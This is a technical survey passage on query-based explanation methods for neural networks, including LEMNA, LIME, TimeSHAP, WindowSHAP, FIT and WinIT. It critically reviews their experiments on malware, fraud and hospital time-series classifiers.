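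The approach assumes sparsity, and *SPEX* leaves its theoretical analysis to future work. The published algorithm it builds on failed on every problem tried in the paper until the researchers modified it. A user can at least check the result on a particular prompt by masking new combinations of its parts, querying the model again and comparing its answers with the recovered terms' predictions.

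## Does LEMNA fix what LIME gets wrong?

LIME fits one linear model to the network's outputs and gives each feature a coefficient. Guo and colleagues saw two problems with this. First, the boundary between "malicious" and "harmless" is curved near many inputs, so a line fitted to samples from beyond the bend can have the wrong slope. Second, a byte's effect on a recurrent network's output depends partly on the bytes around it, but LIME treats the features as independent.

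LEMNA, short for "local explanation method using nonlinear approximation", is designed to fix both problems with LIME. It makes perturbed copies of the input much as LIME does, by setting random subsets of the features to zero. But its regression fits several linear models instead of one, and it keeps the coefficients of neighbouring features close together.

### Linking neighbouring coefficients

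To link the neighbours, LEMNA uses the fused lasso, a limit on how much the coefficients may change from one feature to the next. For a single linear model with M features, the regression is

```
minimise      Σ_i (y_i − β·x_i)²
subject to    |β_2 − β_1| + |β_3 − β_2| + … + |β_M − β_{M−1}| ≤ S
```

where x_i is a perturbed copy and y_i is the network's output for it. A small S forces neighbours to have nearly equal coefficients, so Guo and colleagues expect a model of the form β_1·x1 + β_2·(x2 + x3) + β_3·(x4 + x5) and so on. In a product review, they want the phrase "not worth the price" to get a high score as a whole, instead of "not" on its own.

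Two features with the same coefficient still contribute to the prediction independently. In β_2·(x2 + x3), removing x2 changes the prediction by the same amount whether or not x3 is present. Expressing dependence would require a term such as x2·x3, like the interaction terms that SPEX searches for. In "not bad", the effect of "not" depends on the "bad" that follows it, which a sum of separate scores can't represent.

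The limit can also rule out a correct explanation. In the subtraction task from the section on recurrent networks, the correct scores for the sample sequence were 0, 0, 0.7, 0, 0, −0.6 and 0. The absolute differences between neighbours add up to 2.6. With any smaller S, the regression has to shrink the two nonzero scores or spread them over steps that have no effect. The fused lasso also links only direct neighbours, so it doesn't help explain a network that matches an opening bracket with a closing one 40 tokens later.

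The fused lasso, introduced by Tibshirani and colleagues in 2005, limits both the total size of the coefficients and the differences between neighbouring ones. The limit on total size pushes many coefficients to zero. Guo and colleagues kept only the limit on differences, so their regression doesn't tend to produce a short list of features, and the user has to choose how many to keep.

### Fitting several lines at once

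LEMNA's other component is a mixture regression model. It combines K linear models with coefficients β_1 to β_K:

y = Σ_k π_k·(β_k·x + ε_k).

The weights π_k sum to 1, and ε_k is random noise with variance σ_k². No formula gives the best values directly, because the algorithm would need to know which samples belong to which line before it could fit the lines. Guo and colleagues therefore use expectation-maximisation, which alternates between the two problems:

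1. Guess initial values for all π_k, β_k and σ_k².
2. In the E-step, compute how likely it is that sample i belongs to line k. This share is r_ik = π_k·N(y_i; β_k·x_i, σ_k²) / Σ_j π_j·N(y_i; β_j·x_i, σ_j²), where N is the bell curve of the normal distribution.
3. In the M-step, set π_k to the average of r_ik over all samples, and σ_k² to the average squared error of line k, weighted by r_ik. Refit each β_k to the samples assigned to line k, under the fused-lasso limit.
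4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the values stop changing.

Suppose the network returns 0.95 for one copy, and the mixture has two equally weighted lines, each with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the first line predicts 0.9 and the second 0.3, the E-step assigns 99.5 per cent of the sample to the first. The M-step then moves the first line closer to that sample, which has almost no effect on the second.

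After the last round, LEMNA picks the line that best approximates the boundary near the explained input and ranks the features by that line's coefficients. The other K − 1 lines don't appear in the explanation.

### A better fit can give a worse explanation

The toy PDF detector, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2) + 0.5·x3, shows what can go wrong with this last step. Here x1 is a script, x2 an action on opening and x3 odd fonts. If each line may have a constant term, two lines are enough to fit all eight possible files exactly:

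```
x1 + x2 + 0.5·x3     correct unless both script and action are present
1 + 0.5·x3           correct unless both are absent
```

The file to explain has all three features and a score of 1.5. The first line predicts 2.5 for it and the second predicts 1.5, so LEMNA would choose the second. The script and the action on opening would each score 0, and the fonts 0.5.

Those are the plain gradient's scores. LEMNA has found the flat piece of the function on which the file lies, but the slopes of that piece don't show how the file's features put it there. LIME's equally weighted fit wrongly predicts 1.75 for the same file, but it gives each of the three features a score of 0.5.

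The lines x1 + 0.5·x3 and x2 + 0.5·x3 form a second exact solution. Both lines predict 1.5 for the file. With this solution, LEMNA would give a score of 1 to either the script or the action on opening and 0 to the other, depending on which line it happened to pick. The initial guess can determine which of the two solutions expectation-maximisation reaches.

Another problem with the mixture formula is that its average prediction is a single linear function, like LIME's. The weights π_k are the same for every input, so the average is (Σ_k π_k·β_k)·x. If the first pair of lines has equal weights, for example, their average is 0.5 + 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 0.5·x3.

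A mixture of lines can follow a curve only if it has a rule for which line applies at each input. Mixture-of-experts models use a gating network, which computes the mixture weights from the input. Like LEMNA, *Functional Mixtures-of-Experts* (2022) fits its models by expectation-maximisation with a lasso penalty, but it also updates a gating network in every round. LEMNA has no gating network, and Guo and colleagues give a rule for choosing a line only at the explained input, so their surrogate doesn't specify where each line applies.

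### The experiments on binaries and PDF files

Guo and colleagues tested LEMNA on two kinds of classifier. The first finds where functions begin in a compiled program, an early step in reverse-engineering it. They compiled 2,200 binaries at each of four optimisation levels, O0 to O3, and trained a separate bidirectional RNN for each level. Each network reads up to 200 bytes and labels each byte as a function start or not.

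The second is an MLP that takes 135 yes-or-no properties of a PDF file as input. They trained and tested it on 4,999 malicious and 5,000 harmless files, and it classified 98.6 per cent of the test files correctly. Precision and recall were at least 98.5 per cent for all the RNNs.

In both applications, LEMNA and LIME each used N = 500 perturbed copies per explanation. LEMNA fitted K = 6 lines, with the fused-lasso limit S set to 0.0001 for the bytes and 10,000 for the PDF properties, which are less dependent on each other. LEMNA took about ten seconds per explanation.

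They first compared the surrogate's prediction with the network's, using the root mean square error over the test inputs.

| Classifier | LIME's error | LEMNA's error |
|---|---|---|
| Function starts, O0 | 0.178 | 0.010 |
| Function starts, O1 | 0.153 | 0.020 |
| Function starts, O2 | 0.153 | 0.011 |
| Function starts, O3 | 0.175 | 0.011 |
| PDF malware | 0.118 | 0.026 |

LEMNA's error is smaller by a factor of 8 to 17 on the binaries and 4.5 on the PDF files.

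They then ran three tests on the features each method ranked highest. In the deduction test, they set those features to zero and counted how often the input kept its original label. In the augmentation test, they copied the features' values into a random input of the opposite class and counted how often that input was given the original's label. In the synthetic test, they kept only the selected features and gave the rest random values.

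LEMNA beat LIME and random selection in all three tests. With 25 of the 200 bytes selected at level O0, it scored 5.8 per cent on the deduction test, where lower is better, and 93.9 and 98.0 per cent on the other two, where higher is better. Selecting just five bytes brought the deduction score for the function-start detectors down to 25 per cent or less. On the PDF detector, copying five properties into a file of the opposite class changed the file's label in 75 per cent of cases.

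The explanations also made sense to people who know machine code. Compilers often fill the gap before a function with the byte 90, an instruction that does nothing, and LEMNA marked those bytes as the reason for several correct detections. In another case, the function started with the byte 31, and LEMNA marked the next two bytes, ed 5e. These three bytes open a utility routine called _start. The byte 31 is also common in the middle of functions, so it makes sense that the network relied on the two bytes after it.

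### What the small approximation error measures

The errors in the table are less impressive than they look, because Guo and colleagues fitted a surrogate around each test input and compared its prediction with the network's only at that input. A surrogate that ignored every feature and always returned the network's output for that input would have an error of zero.

LIME with a wide kernel isn't fitted to match the network at that one point. On the toy detector, narrowing the kernel until LIME did match the network there almost removed the script from the explanation. A fairer comparison would have used new perturbed copies that neither method had been fitted to.

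Another reason for caution is that Guo and colleagues fitted 1,200 coefficients to 500 samples, since each of the six lines has one coefficient for each of 200 bytes. In an appendix, they justify fitting one class at a time by warning that more parameters need more samples.

For the recurrent networks, the fused lasso removes most of this freedom, and perhaps too much. If the differences between neighbours add up to at most 0.0001, no two coefficients of a line can be more than 0.0001 apart. If the regression uses LIME's on-off units, the predicted effect of removing the five best bytes differs from that of removing any other five by at most 0.0005. In the network itself, removing the five best bytes changed the label in at least three cases out of four. A line that nearly flat can still rank the bytes correctly, but it can't be an accurate model of how much each one matters. (Raw byte values,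 which go up to 255, would loosen the limit, and the paper doesn't specify which units the regression uses.)

Warnecke and colleagues saw the effect in their own implementation of LEMNA, which used a limit of 0.001 for sequences. When they applied it to a recurrent network that detects vulnerable source code, it gave high scores to a large share of the tokens, which they attribute to the fused lasso. Scaling nearly equal coefficients so that the largest is 1 leaves most of the others close to 1 too.

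For the PDF detector, the limit has practically no effect. An S of 10,000 allows an average jump of about 75 between neighbouring coefficients, while the network's output lies between 0 and 1. The 135 properties are also in arbitrary order, so there would be no reason to smooth between neighbours. Without an effective limit, LEMNA fits an ordinary mixture of six linear models with 810 coefficients in total. If the 500 samples are split evenly, each model gets about 83 of them for its 135 coefficients. Infinitely many sets of coefficients then fit those samples equally well, and the algorithm returns one of them.

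One of the published PDF explanations suggests the same problem. For a correctly detected malicious file, three of the top five properties have the value zero. Perturbing the file by setting properties to zero never changes these three, so the samples contain no information about them. Either Guo and colleagues perturbed the PDF files differently from how they describe, or the coefficients for these three properties are arbitrary.

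### What the feature tests can support

The three feature tests are better evidence because they query the network again instead of comparing it with the surrogate. They show that LEMNA's top features affect the classification, but not that either repair is responsible, since Guo and colleagues never tested LEMNA without one of them.

The sensitivity tests in the LEMNA paper come closest to showing whether the mixture and the fused lasso help. Reducing K from 6 to 4 changed the deduction score from 5.79 to 5.80 per cent, and raising S from 0.0001 to 0.001 changed it to 5.83. The paper presents these small changes as a sign that the method is robust, which it may be, but they would also be expected if the extra lines contributed little. A run with K = 1 would have settled whether the mixture helps at all, and a run with a very large S on the binaries would have done the same for the fused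 lasso.

The code doesn't settle this question either. The repository *Black-box explanation of deep learning models using mixture regression models* describes LEMNA as a mixture with fused lasso in one place and as "the model of Fused LASSO regression" in another. Its PDF example uses a different model, a Dirichlet process mixture, which infers the number of linear components from the data. That model comes from a companion paper by some of the same researchers, and the repository fits it to the network's predictions for a whole group of files at once. Reproducing LEMNA's PDF results would require rewriting that part.

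The choice of baselines also makes the results look stronger. In the 15 binary cases that Guo and colleagues print, the marked bytes are all within a few positions of the predicted function start. A rule that always picks the five bytes nearest that start needs no queries and might have done well on the same tests. It would be a much stronger baseline than random selection from 200 bytes.

On the PDF detector, LIME did no better than selecting features at random. Guo and colleagues blame the sparse feature vectors, which make the decision boundary less smooth. But when Warnecke and colleagues removed features from a rebuilt version of this detector, LIME did better than LEMNA. Their network had different layers and their LEMNA used three linear models instead of six, so this isn't an exact replication, but it suggests that LIME's failure in the original study came more from how it was set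 up than from the data.

Guo and colleagues gave no numbers for SHAP, which they dismissed in a footnote. They also didn't try single-byte occlusion, which would have needed 201 queries per sequence, compared with LEMNA's 500.

They also had full access to their own networks, so they could have included white-box methods. Arras and colleagues had published relevance propagation for LSTMs in 2017, a year before LEMNA. Their repository, *LRP for LSTM*, implements the method for a bidirectional LSTM, along with gradient × input.

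### Repairing the classifiers

Guo and colleagues also used the explanations to correct errors. One RNN missed the start of the _start routine, and LEMNA traced the error to the bytes 50 fd just before it. These bytes belong to a jump instruction that usually occurs in the middle of a function. To weaken this association, the researchers copied the sequence, replaced the misleading bytes in the copies with random values, added the copies to the training data and retrained the network.

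They did this for every error, replacing the five most misleading features and adding 2 to 15 copies each time. At level O2, missed function starts fell from 107 to 59 and false alarms from 129 to 62, out of about four million bytes. At level O3, missed starts fell from 83 to 15, but false alarms only from 41 to 39. For the PDF detector, missed malicious files fell from 28 to 10, and harmless files wrongly flagged fell from 13 to 5.

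These numbers probably overstate the benefit. According to *Black-box explanation of deep learning models using mixture regression models*, the procedure patches the network's "testing errors". If the same test set supplies both the errors to fix and the final score, the retrained network was trained on close copies of the inputs it is tested on. It could correct those errors without learning anything that carries over to new programs.

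Guo and colleagues also did not run a control that replaced five randomly chosen features instead of LEMNA's five. Adding near-copies of misclassified inputs would probably help somewhat whichever features were changed. The improvement can be credited to the explanations only if LEMNA's features help more than random ones on a test set not used in the repair.

### Later judgements and alternatives

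Bhusal, Veerabhadran and colleagues (2022) write in *SoK*, a review of explanation methods for security software, that LEMNA addresses LIME's assumption that features are independent, but may not perform as well as LIME and SHAP in practice. They didn't test LEMNA themselves and rely on Warnecke and colleagues, whose deletion tests support the comparison with LIME but not the one with SHAP. LEMNA did worse than LIME on all four security systems, but better than SHAP on three of them.

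*Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution* (Jin, Wei and colleagues, 2020) later presented a different way to explain whole phrases, which was also one of LEMNA's aims. The method computes an importance score for a phrase that is meant to be independent of the phrase's context. This handles the "not bad" problem more directly than the fused lasso does, because a phrase's score can differ from the sum of its words' scores. People who compared explanations for LSTMs and the language model BERT rated the method's explanations significantly higher than the alternatives.

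*InteDisUX*, by Tran, Zhang and colleagues, describes how some descendants of LIME for time series divide the sequence into segments before switching whole segments on and off. Segmenting also groups neighbours, but before the queries instead of during the regression. If a 200-byte sequence has 20 segments, a single linear model has 20 coefficients to estimate from 500 samples, and each perturbed copy removes related bytes together. However, the analyst has to decide where each segment begins and ends.

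## How are long sequences and time series explained from queries?

A hospital record with 20 measurements at each of 100 hours has 2,000 cells. Removing one cell at a time takes 2,001 queries, including one for the full record, but it misses overlap between cells, which is normal in a time series. If a patient has a fever, the 3 p.m. temperature gives mostly the same information as the 2 p.m. temperature, so removing either one alone changes the model's output little. Testing every combination of cells is infeasible because there are 2^2000 of them.

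In a recurrent network, changing the input at hour 5 alters the hidden state at that hour and every later one. Perturbing only the latest step therefore misses most of the inputs the prediction depends on. Most of the methods below also perturb earlier steps, and those based on Shapley values mostly score groups of cells instead of single cells.

### TimeSHAP

In *TimeSHAP*, Bento, Saleiro and colleagues (2021) compute separate scores for events (everything recorded at one step), for features (one measurement over the whole sequence) and for cells. Let X be the input, with one row per feature and one column per event, and let B be a background of the same shape that holds each feature's average in the training data. D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for everything that stays and a 0 for everything removed. The perturbed inputs are

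```
removing events       X·D + B·(I − D)
removing features     D·X + (I − D)·B
```

KernelSHAP then fits its regression to the network's answers. The event scores add up to f(X) − f(B), and so do the feature scores.

A sequence of 286 events still has 2^286 coalitions, so TimeSHAP first looks for old events that it can treat as one. It splits the sequence into an old part and a recent part, and computes the exact Shapley value of the old part from four queries:

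old part = ½·[f(old only) − f(neither)] + ½·[f(both) − f(recent only)].

TimeSHAP begins with only the latest event in the recent part and moves the split back one event at a time. It stops when the old part's score falls below a tolerance η, then groups all the old events. For example, if the four outputs are 0.04, 0.02, 0.80 and 0.79, the old part scores 0.015, which is below a tolerance of 0.025. In one sequence of 286 events, TimeSHAP stopped with nine recent events. This search needs only 20 different queries, and the nine events and the group form 1,024 coalitions, few enough to test all of them.

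Individual old events can matter even when their total effect is small. If one raises a fraud score by 0.2 and another lowers it by 0.2, the group scores about zero and the analyst sees neither effect.

To score cells, TimeSHAP treats events and features as important if their own scores exceed a second threshold, and selects the cells where they cross. In a grid of 60 events and 10 features, two important events and three important features cross in six cells. TimeSHAP scores these six separately and puts the other 594 into seven groups, so the regression estimates 13 scores instead of 600.

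### A bank-fraud detector

Bento and colleagues at Feedzai, a company that sells fraud detection, tried TimeSHAP on one of the company's own networks. The network uses a GRU to detect when criminals have taken over a customer's bank account. Its data contain about 20 million events, roughly 70 per cent logins, 20 per cent transactions and 10 per cent "enrolments", such as a changed password or a new device.

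They pruned 1,000 sequences that the network had flagged, and sampled up to 32,000 coalitions for each.

| | No pruning | η = 0.025 | η = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median number of events | 138.5 | 14 | 9 |
| Mean number of events | 182.1 | 32.9 | 19.7 |
| Sequences short enough for exact scores | 10.0% | 58.3% | 78.8% |
| Variation of scores between runs (standard deviation ÷ mean) | 1.71 | 0.98 | 0.68 |

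Pruning at η = 0.025 cuts the median length of flagged sequences to 10 per cent of the original, the figure the paper gives for flagged sequences in general. The mean falls only to 18 per cent because a few sequences stay very long. Pruning also makes the scores more stable, but at this setting they still vary between runs by about as much as their average size.

The latest event contributed 41 per cent of the score on average, so most of the evidence came from earlier events. In one sequence of 286 events, the latest transaction contributed only 0.001 of a score of 0.84, while an enrolment four events earlier contributed 0.48. A login and a transaction followed the enrolment, a pattern that fraud analysts know from stolen accounts. A method that perturbed only the latest event would have missed the contributions of the earlier ones.

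The client's age had the third-highest average score among the features, 0.090, behind transaction type and event type. This led Bento and colleagues to suspect discrimination, and a later audit found more false positives among older clients, although the paper gives no figures for the difference. The audit was necessary because older people are also more often victims of this fraud, so even a fair detector might give weight to age. Attribution scores alone could not have shown the difference in false positives, because measuring it requires the true outcomes.

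Two features whose values never changed scored zero in every sequence. With an average background, a feature gets no credit when its value is average, as a constant feature's always is, even if the network relies on it. A zero baseline has the same effect on features whose value is zero. The study also does not test fidelity. Its main evidence is that the explanations matched what fraud analysts already believed.

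### Windows and sensors

Nayebi, Tipirneni and colleagues object in *WindowSHAP* that TimeSHAP assumes the earliest steps matter least. The objection is only partly fair, because TimeSHAP checks the score of the older events before grouping them. But if a decisive event happened early, TimeSHAP can't prune much and has to score a long sequence event by event.

WindowSHAP groups neighbouring steps wherever they are in the sequence. It comes in three versions:

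- The stationary version cuts each variable's series into windows of equal length, computes a Shapley value for each window and divides it equally among the window's steps.
- The sliding version moves a window along the sequence. At each position it scores the inside and the outside of the window for every variable, and each step finally gets the average from all windows that covered it.
- The dynamic version starts with one window per variable and halves any window that scores above a threshold, until no window does or the number of windows reaches a limit.

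For a network that reads 62 variables over 120 hours, grouping each variable's hours into windows of ten reduces 7,440 cells to 744 windows. According to Nayebi and colleagues, this saves 80 per cent of the computing time.

They also count the cancelling of opposite scores from neighbouring steps within a window as an advantage, because they take it as a sign that the window is insignificant. But cancelling can hide the steps that the network uses. In the subtraction task from the section on recurrent networks, a window containing both numbers would score 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1, and the dynamic version might never split it. Its rule, as stated, also splits only windows with high positive scores, so a window with strong evidence against the prediction stays whole.

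Nayebi and colleagues tested WindowSHAP on three recurrent networks for hospital data, using 50 samples for each. They altered the time steps that each method ranked highest and measured how much the network's error grew. On recordings from brain-injury patients, altering WindowSHAP's top steps increased the error more than twice as much as altering those of TimeSHAP or KernelSHAP. On a second brain-injury dataset, TimeSHAP did about as well as WindowSHAP. On MIMIC-III, a public set of intensive-care records from a Boston hospital, KernelSHAP did slightly better in one of the two tests. The evidence that WindowSHAP is much faster is stronger than the evidence that its explanations are better.

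*ShaTS* (2025), a method for explaining the anomaly detectors that monitor industrial plants, can group inputs by sensor, giving one score to each of 44 sensors and actuators however long the time window is. Its running time stays nearly constant as the window grows, while scoring each sensor's reading at each time step and adding up the results soon takes more than a second per window. With this grouping, the operator learns which sensor caused an alarm but not at what point in the window it did so.

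Groups can also combine variables. *TempShap* (2026) describes GroupSegment-SHAP, a method from the same year that scores several variables together over a stretch of time. This makes sense for measurements such as heart rate and blood pressure, which often change together.

To explain a model as a whole, an analyst can search for the window of each feature that the model relies on most. Sood and Craven (2021) do this with permutations in *Feature Importance Explanations for Temporal Black-Box Models*. Their method, TIME, also reports each feature's overall importance and whether the order of the values within the window matters. It doesn't explain single predictions.

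### Irregular hospital records

Patients stay in hospital for different lengths of time, and not every variable is measured every day. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Irregular Temporal Classification of Multidrug Resistance Acquisition* (Escudero-Arnanz, Soguero-Ruiz and colleagues, 2024) adapts TimeSHAP to such data. The records covered 3,502 intensive-care patients in Madrid, 548 of whom had a culture of bacteria resistant to several antibiotics. A GRU estimated the risk of resistance on each of up to 14 days.

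Their version, IT-SHAP, explains every day's estimate separately and perturbs only the days up to that point. A mask M of ones and zeros marks which cells exist, so the perturbed input for day t is

(X ⊙ M)·D + B·(I − D),

with all matrices cut off after day t. In this formula, the mask covers the patient's data but not the background. "Removing" a day without measurements therefore fills it with average values, and the perturbed record contains more data than the original. Missing values can also be informative, since doctors order more tests when they are worried, and an average hides that.

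According to IT-SHAP, early cultures of *Staphylococcus* and *Pseudomonas* that were not yet resistant raised the network's estimate of later resistance. A specialist found the explanations consistent with clinical knowledge. Escudero-Arnanz and colleagues didn't test whether the explanations were faithful to the network, but they nevertheless suggest isolating patients who arrive with such cultures. The scores don't support this step, because they explain only the network's estimate, and an infection can help a network predict resistance without causing it.

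### What replaces a removed value?

Suppose a patient's heart rate over four hours is 118, 121, 124 and 127 beats per minute, and we want to remove the 124. Zhao and colleagues list several replacements used for removed values, including zeros, averages, random segments of real data and generated values.

| Replacement | Possible value | What the network then reads |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | The heart stops for an hour |
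| Average over all patients | 85 | A sudden drop, then a sudden rise |
| Value from another patient | 72 | The same, though 72 is a real measurement |
| Draw from a generative model, given the other readings | 123 | A plausible record |

The first three are forms of marginal replacement, which ignores the values of the other cells. The last is conditional replacement, which produces more realistic inputs and also changes what the scores mean.

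For example, a network might receive two readings taken an hour apart by one sensor, each scaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The readings have a correlation of 0.9, and the network outputs the later one. When both readings are 2, the output is 2. If we replace removed readings with their mean, the earlier reading scores 0 because removing it doesn't change the output, while the later one scores 2.

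With conditional replacement, when only the earlier reading is known, the later one is drawn from its distribution given the earlier one, which has a mean of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. The earlier reading therefore raises the average output from 0 to 1.8 if it is added first and doesn't change it if added second, so its Shapley value is 0.9. The later reading raises the output by 2 if added first and by 0.2 if added second, so its Shapley value is 1.1. The earlier reading gets almost half the credit even though the network ignores it.

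Now give the network an extra reaction to sharp drops:

f(x1, x2) = x2 + 5·ReLU(x1 − x2 − 1.5).

If the readings follow a normal distribution, a drop of more than 1.5 occurs in about one pair in 2,500. So the new network agrees with the old one on nearly all real data, and it still outputs 2 for our pair. But replacing the later reading with its mean creates the pair (2, 0), for which the new network outputs 2.5.

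| Network | Mean replacement: earlier, later | Conditional replacement: earlier, later |
|---|---|---|
| Later reading only | 0, 2 | 0.9, 1.1 |
| With reaction to sharp drops | 1.25, 0.75 | 0.9, 1.1 |

The mean-replacement scores changed completely because of how the network treats a pair that almost never occurs. They correctly describe the network's reaction to that pair, which matters if a sensor can fail or an attacker can fake its readings. But they are misleading for a doctor who wants to know why the alarm went off for this patient.

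The right choice therefore depends on the question. An auditor who wants to know whether a fraud detector uses clients' age needs marginal replacement, because conditional replacement would assign importance to age even if the network ignored it, as long as the other inputs revealed the client's age. Conditional replacement is better for a doctor who wants to know which measurement indicated that a patient was getting worse.

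Conditional replacement also needs a model of the data, trained on records similar to the network's own. A customer who can only send queries may not have such records. Errors in the model also affect the scores. Nayebi and colleagues define an absent feature by a conditional average in their formulas, but they describe no model for estimating that average.

Unrealistic inputs can also distort tests of explanations. One test in the WindowSHAP study replaces an important value with the maximum of the series minus that value. If a patient's heart rate peaks at 100, a reading of 80 becomes 20. The error may then grow because the network has lost an important reading, or because it was never trained on a heart rate of 20.

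### FIT

In *What went wrong and when?*, Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues (2020) use conditional replacement in a method called FIT ("feature importance in time"). FIT applies to networks that update a prediction, such as a patient's risk of dying, at every step. It scores a reading by how much of the latest update that reading explains.

Let P_old be the prediction before step t, P_new the prediction after all readings at step t, and P_S the prediction when only the readings in S are observed at step t. The score is

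I(S, t) = KL(P_new ‖ P_old) − KL(P_new ‖ P_S),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. To compute P_S, FIT draws the unobserved readings from a generative model, given the past and the readings in S, and averages the network's predictions over the draws.

Suppose the new readings raise a patient's risk from 0.2 to 0.8. The first term is then 0.83. If blood pressure alone would have raised the risk to 0.7, the second term is 0.03 and blood pressure scores 0.81. A reading that would leave the risk at 0.2 on its own scores 0, and one that would lower it to 0.1 on its own scores −0.53.

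The number of queries is proportional to the number of cells. With ten draws per cell, a record of 2,000 cells takes about 20,000 queries.

Because FIT adds a reading instead of removing one, it detects readings that can substitute for each other, which single-feature occlusion misses. If either of two readings would have raised the alarm alone, both get full credit. If the alarm needs both, both may get no credit unless the user scores them as a pair, which FIT allows. No reading can score above zero when the prediction doesn't change, so a fever that keeps a patient's risk at 0.8 for ten hours gets credit only for the hour in which the risk rose.

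### WinIT and delayed effects

FIT also misses a reading whose effect comes later, since it looks only at the prediction at the same step. Leung, Rooke and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Prediction*, designed WinIT, short for "windowed feature importance in time", to correct this. To score the reading of sensor S at step a for the prediction at a later step b, WinIT removes the sensor's readings twice, from a to b and from a + 1 to b, and subtracts the effects:

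I(S, a, b) = i(a, b) − i(a + 1, b),

where i is the total absolute change in the predicted probabilities. The final score is the average over the next N steps.

Suppose a spike at step 5 makes the network raise its alarm probability from 0.1 to 0.9 at step 7. Removing steps 5 to 7 removes the spike, so the two class probabilities change by 0.8 each and the total change i(5, 7) is 1.6. Removing only steps 6 and 7 leaves the spike in place and changes nothing, so step 5 scores 1.6 − 0 = 1.6. Step 4 scores 1.6 − 1.6 = 0, because removing steps 4 to 7 has the same effect as removing steps 5 to 7.

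WinIT removes a reading along with the ones that follow it, because later readings often repeat earlier ones. Deleting a single high temperature would have little effect on the prediction if readings from the next five hours also showed a fever.

Its generative model predicts the removed readings only from readings before the gap. It doesn't use what other sensors recorded during the gap, so the values it samples can contradict them. A patient's sampled heart rate might stay steady while the recorded blood pressure collapses.

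### Tests on series with a known answer

Both groups tested their methods on artificial series with three features. In the "spike" data, the label changes from 0 to 1 at the first spike in one particular feature, and in the "delayed spike" data it changes some steps later. In the "state" data, a hidden state determines which feature drives the label, and only the moments when the state switches count as important. The table gives the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 if a method ranks all truly important cells first.

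| Method | Spike, Tonekaboni and colleagues | Spike, Leung and colleagues | Delayed spike, Leung and colleagues | State, Tonekaboni and colleagues | State, Leung and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIT | 0.866 | 0.803 | 0.002 | 0.171 | 0.230 |
| WinIT | – | 1.000 | 0.996 | – | 0.260 |
| Occlusion, random values | 0.894 | 0.187 | 0.005 | 0.023 | 0.027 |
| Occlusion, values from the data | 0.932 | 0.944 | 0.005 | 0.025 | 0.027 |
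| Integrated gradients | 0.671 | 0.378 | 0.421 | 0.041 | 0.022 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.520 | 0.887 | 0.883 | 0.038 | 0.022 |
| Dynamask | – | 0.503 | 0.502 | – | 0.278 |

WinIT works as intended. FIT and occlusion both fail on delayed spikes. Occlusion presumably fails because the versions tested, like FIT, compared predictions only at the altered step. Measuring its effect on a later output would avoid that problem. Dynamask, which learns a mask over the whole input, performs best on the state data.

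On the simple spike data, occlusion with values drawn from the data beat FIT in both studies, so a generative model isn't always worth using. Scores for other methods differed widely between the studies, although the task was nominally the same. Occlusion with random values scored 0.894 in one study and 0.187 in the other, while DeepLIFT scored 0.520 and 0.887, respectively. Small differences within a single study are therefore weak evidence that one method is better than another.

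The state data favour FIT and WinIT by design. The label depends on the current value of the driving feature at every step, so an explanation that marks this feature throughout describes the network correctly. The benchmark scores it as wrong because it accepts only the switches as correct answers. Tonekaboni and colleagues criticise gradient methods for marking the feature throughout.

They also used MIMIC-III, where nobody knows which readings truly matter. They replaced each patient's 50 highest-scored readings with the preceding values and measured the drop in the network's AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. For a network that predicts death, replacing the readings chosen by FIT lowered AUROC by 0.133, compared with 0.095 for occlusion with random values and 0.087 for LIME. This test used only patients whose predicted risk had changed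 by more than 0.85, which suits a method that scores changes. For a network that predicts treatments such as ventilation, the drop was 0.050 for FIT, less than for LIME (0.064) and integrated gradients (0.068).

Leung and colleagues point out a bias in this kind of test. To remove the information in a reading, the test also overwrites all later readings from the same sensor. In a 48-hour record, marking hour 2 as important therefore overwrites 47 values, while marking hour 47 overwrites only two. They tried stopping the overwriting once the sensor's value has changed considerably, and also fixing the total number of overwritten values. The choice of rule can reverse which method looks better, so they recommend reporting results under several rules.

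### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

Newer benchmarks test more of these choices separately. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (2025) compares eight ways of cutting a series into segments, including equal-length segments, with four classifiers. Its tests need a score for each time point, so it splits each segment's score evenly among the segment's points, which preserves the total. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025) uses artificial data to study why such tests can give different results for different classes. For example, in the spike task, erasing the spike changes the prediction, but removing part of a series without a spike cannot turn it into a positive case.

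*xaitimesynth* (2026) is a Python package for building artificial time series whose important parts are known, which should make comparisons like the two above easier to repeat under the same conditions. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) covers images, time series and tables, and defines a feature's true importance by intervening on the input. By this definition, the earlier reading in the two-reading example has an importance of 0 for the simple network, and the 0.9 from conditional replacement is an error. Such a benchmark can show which method best recovers the effects of interventions, but not whether a doctor should prefer those effects to conditional scores.

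## Can hidden gradients be estimated, or the hidden network replaced by a copy?

The customer of a remote service doesn't get the network's gradients but can estimate a slope from two outputs. With enough queries, the customer can also train a network to imitate the hidden one and apply white-box methods to the imitation, or extract a decision tree or state machine that a person can read.

### Estimating the slopes one feature at a time

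The simplest estimate is a finite difference. The user changes one feature by a small step σ and divides the change in the output by the step:

g_i = (f(x + σ·e_i) − f(x))/σ,

where e_i has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. For d features this takes d + 1 queries, or 136 for the PDF detector Mimicus+.

The error in these gradient estimates shrinks as the step gets smaller. *MAFT* (2024), which uses such estimates to test networks for unfair treatment, gives an example in which the estimate at the point (2, 3) is (4.001, 6.001). A step of 0.001 produces these numbers for f = x1² + x2², whose true gradient there is (4, 6).

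Very small steps are a problem if the service rounds its answers. Berahas, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Gradient Approximations in Derivative-Free Optimization*, derive a bound on the error, which for a single feature is

Lσ/2 + 2ε/σ.

Here L limits how fast the slope can change, and ε is the largest error in a returned output. Rounding to two decimals gives ε = 0.005. With L = 1, the estimated slope can be off by about 1 for a step of 0.01, but only by about 0.14 for the best step, 2√(ε/L) ≈ 0.14. Stepping in both directions and taking the difference is usually more accurate but needs 2d queries.

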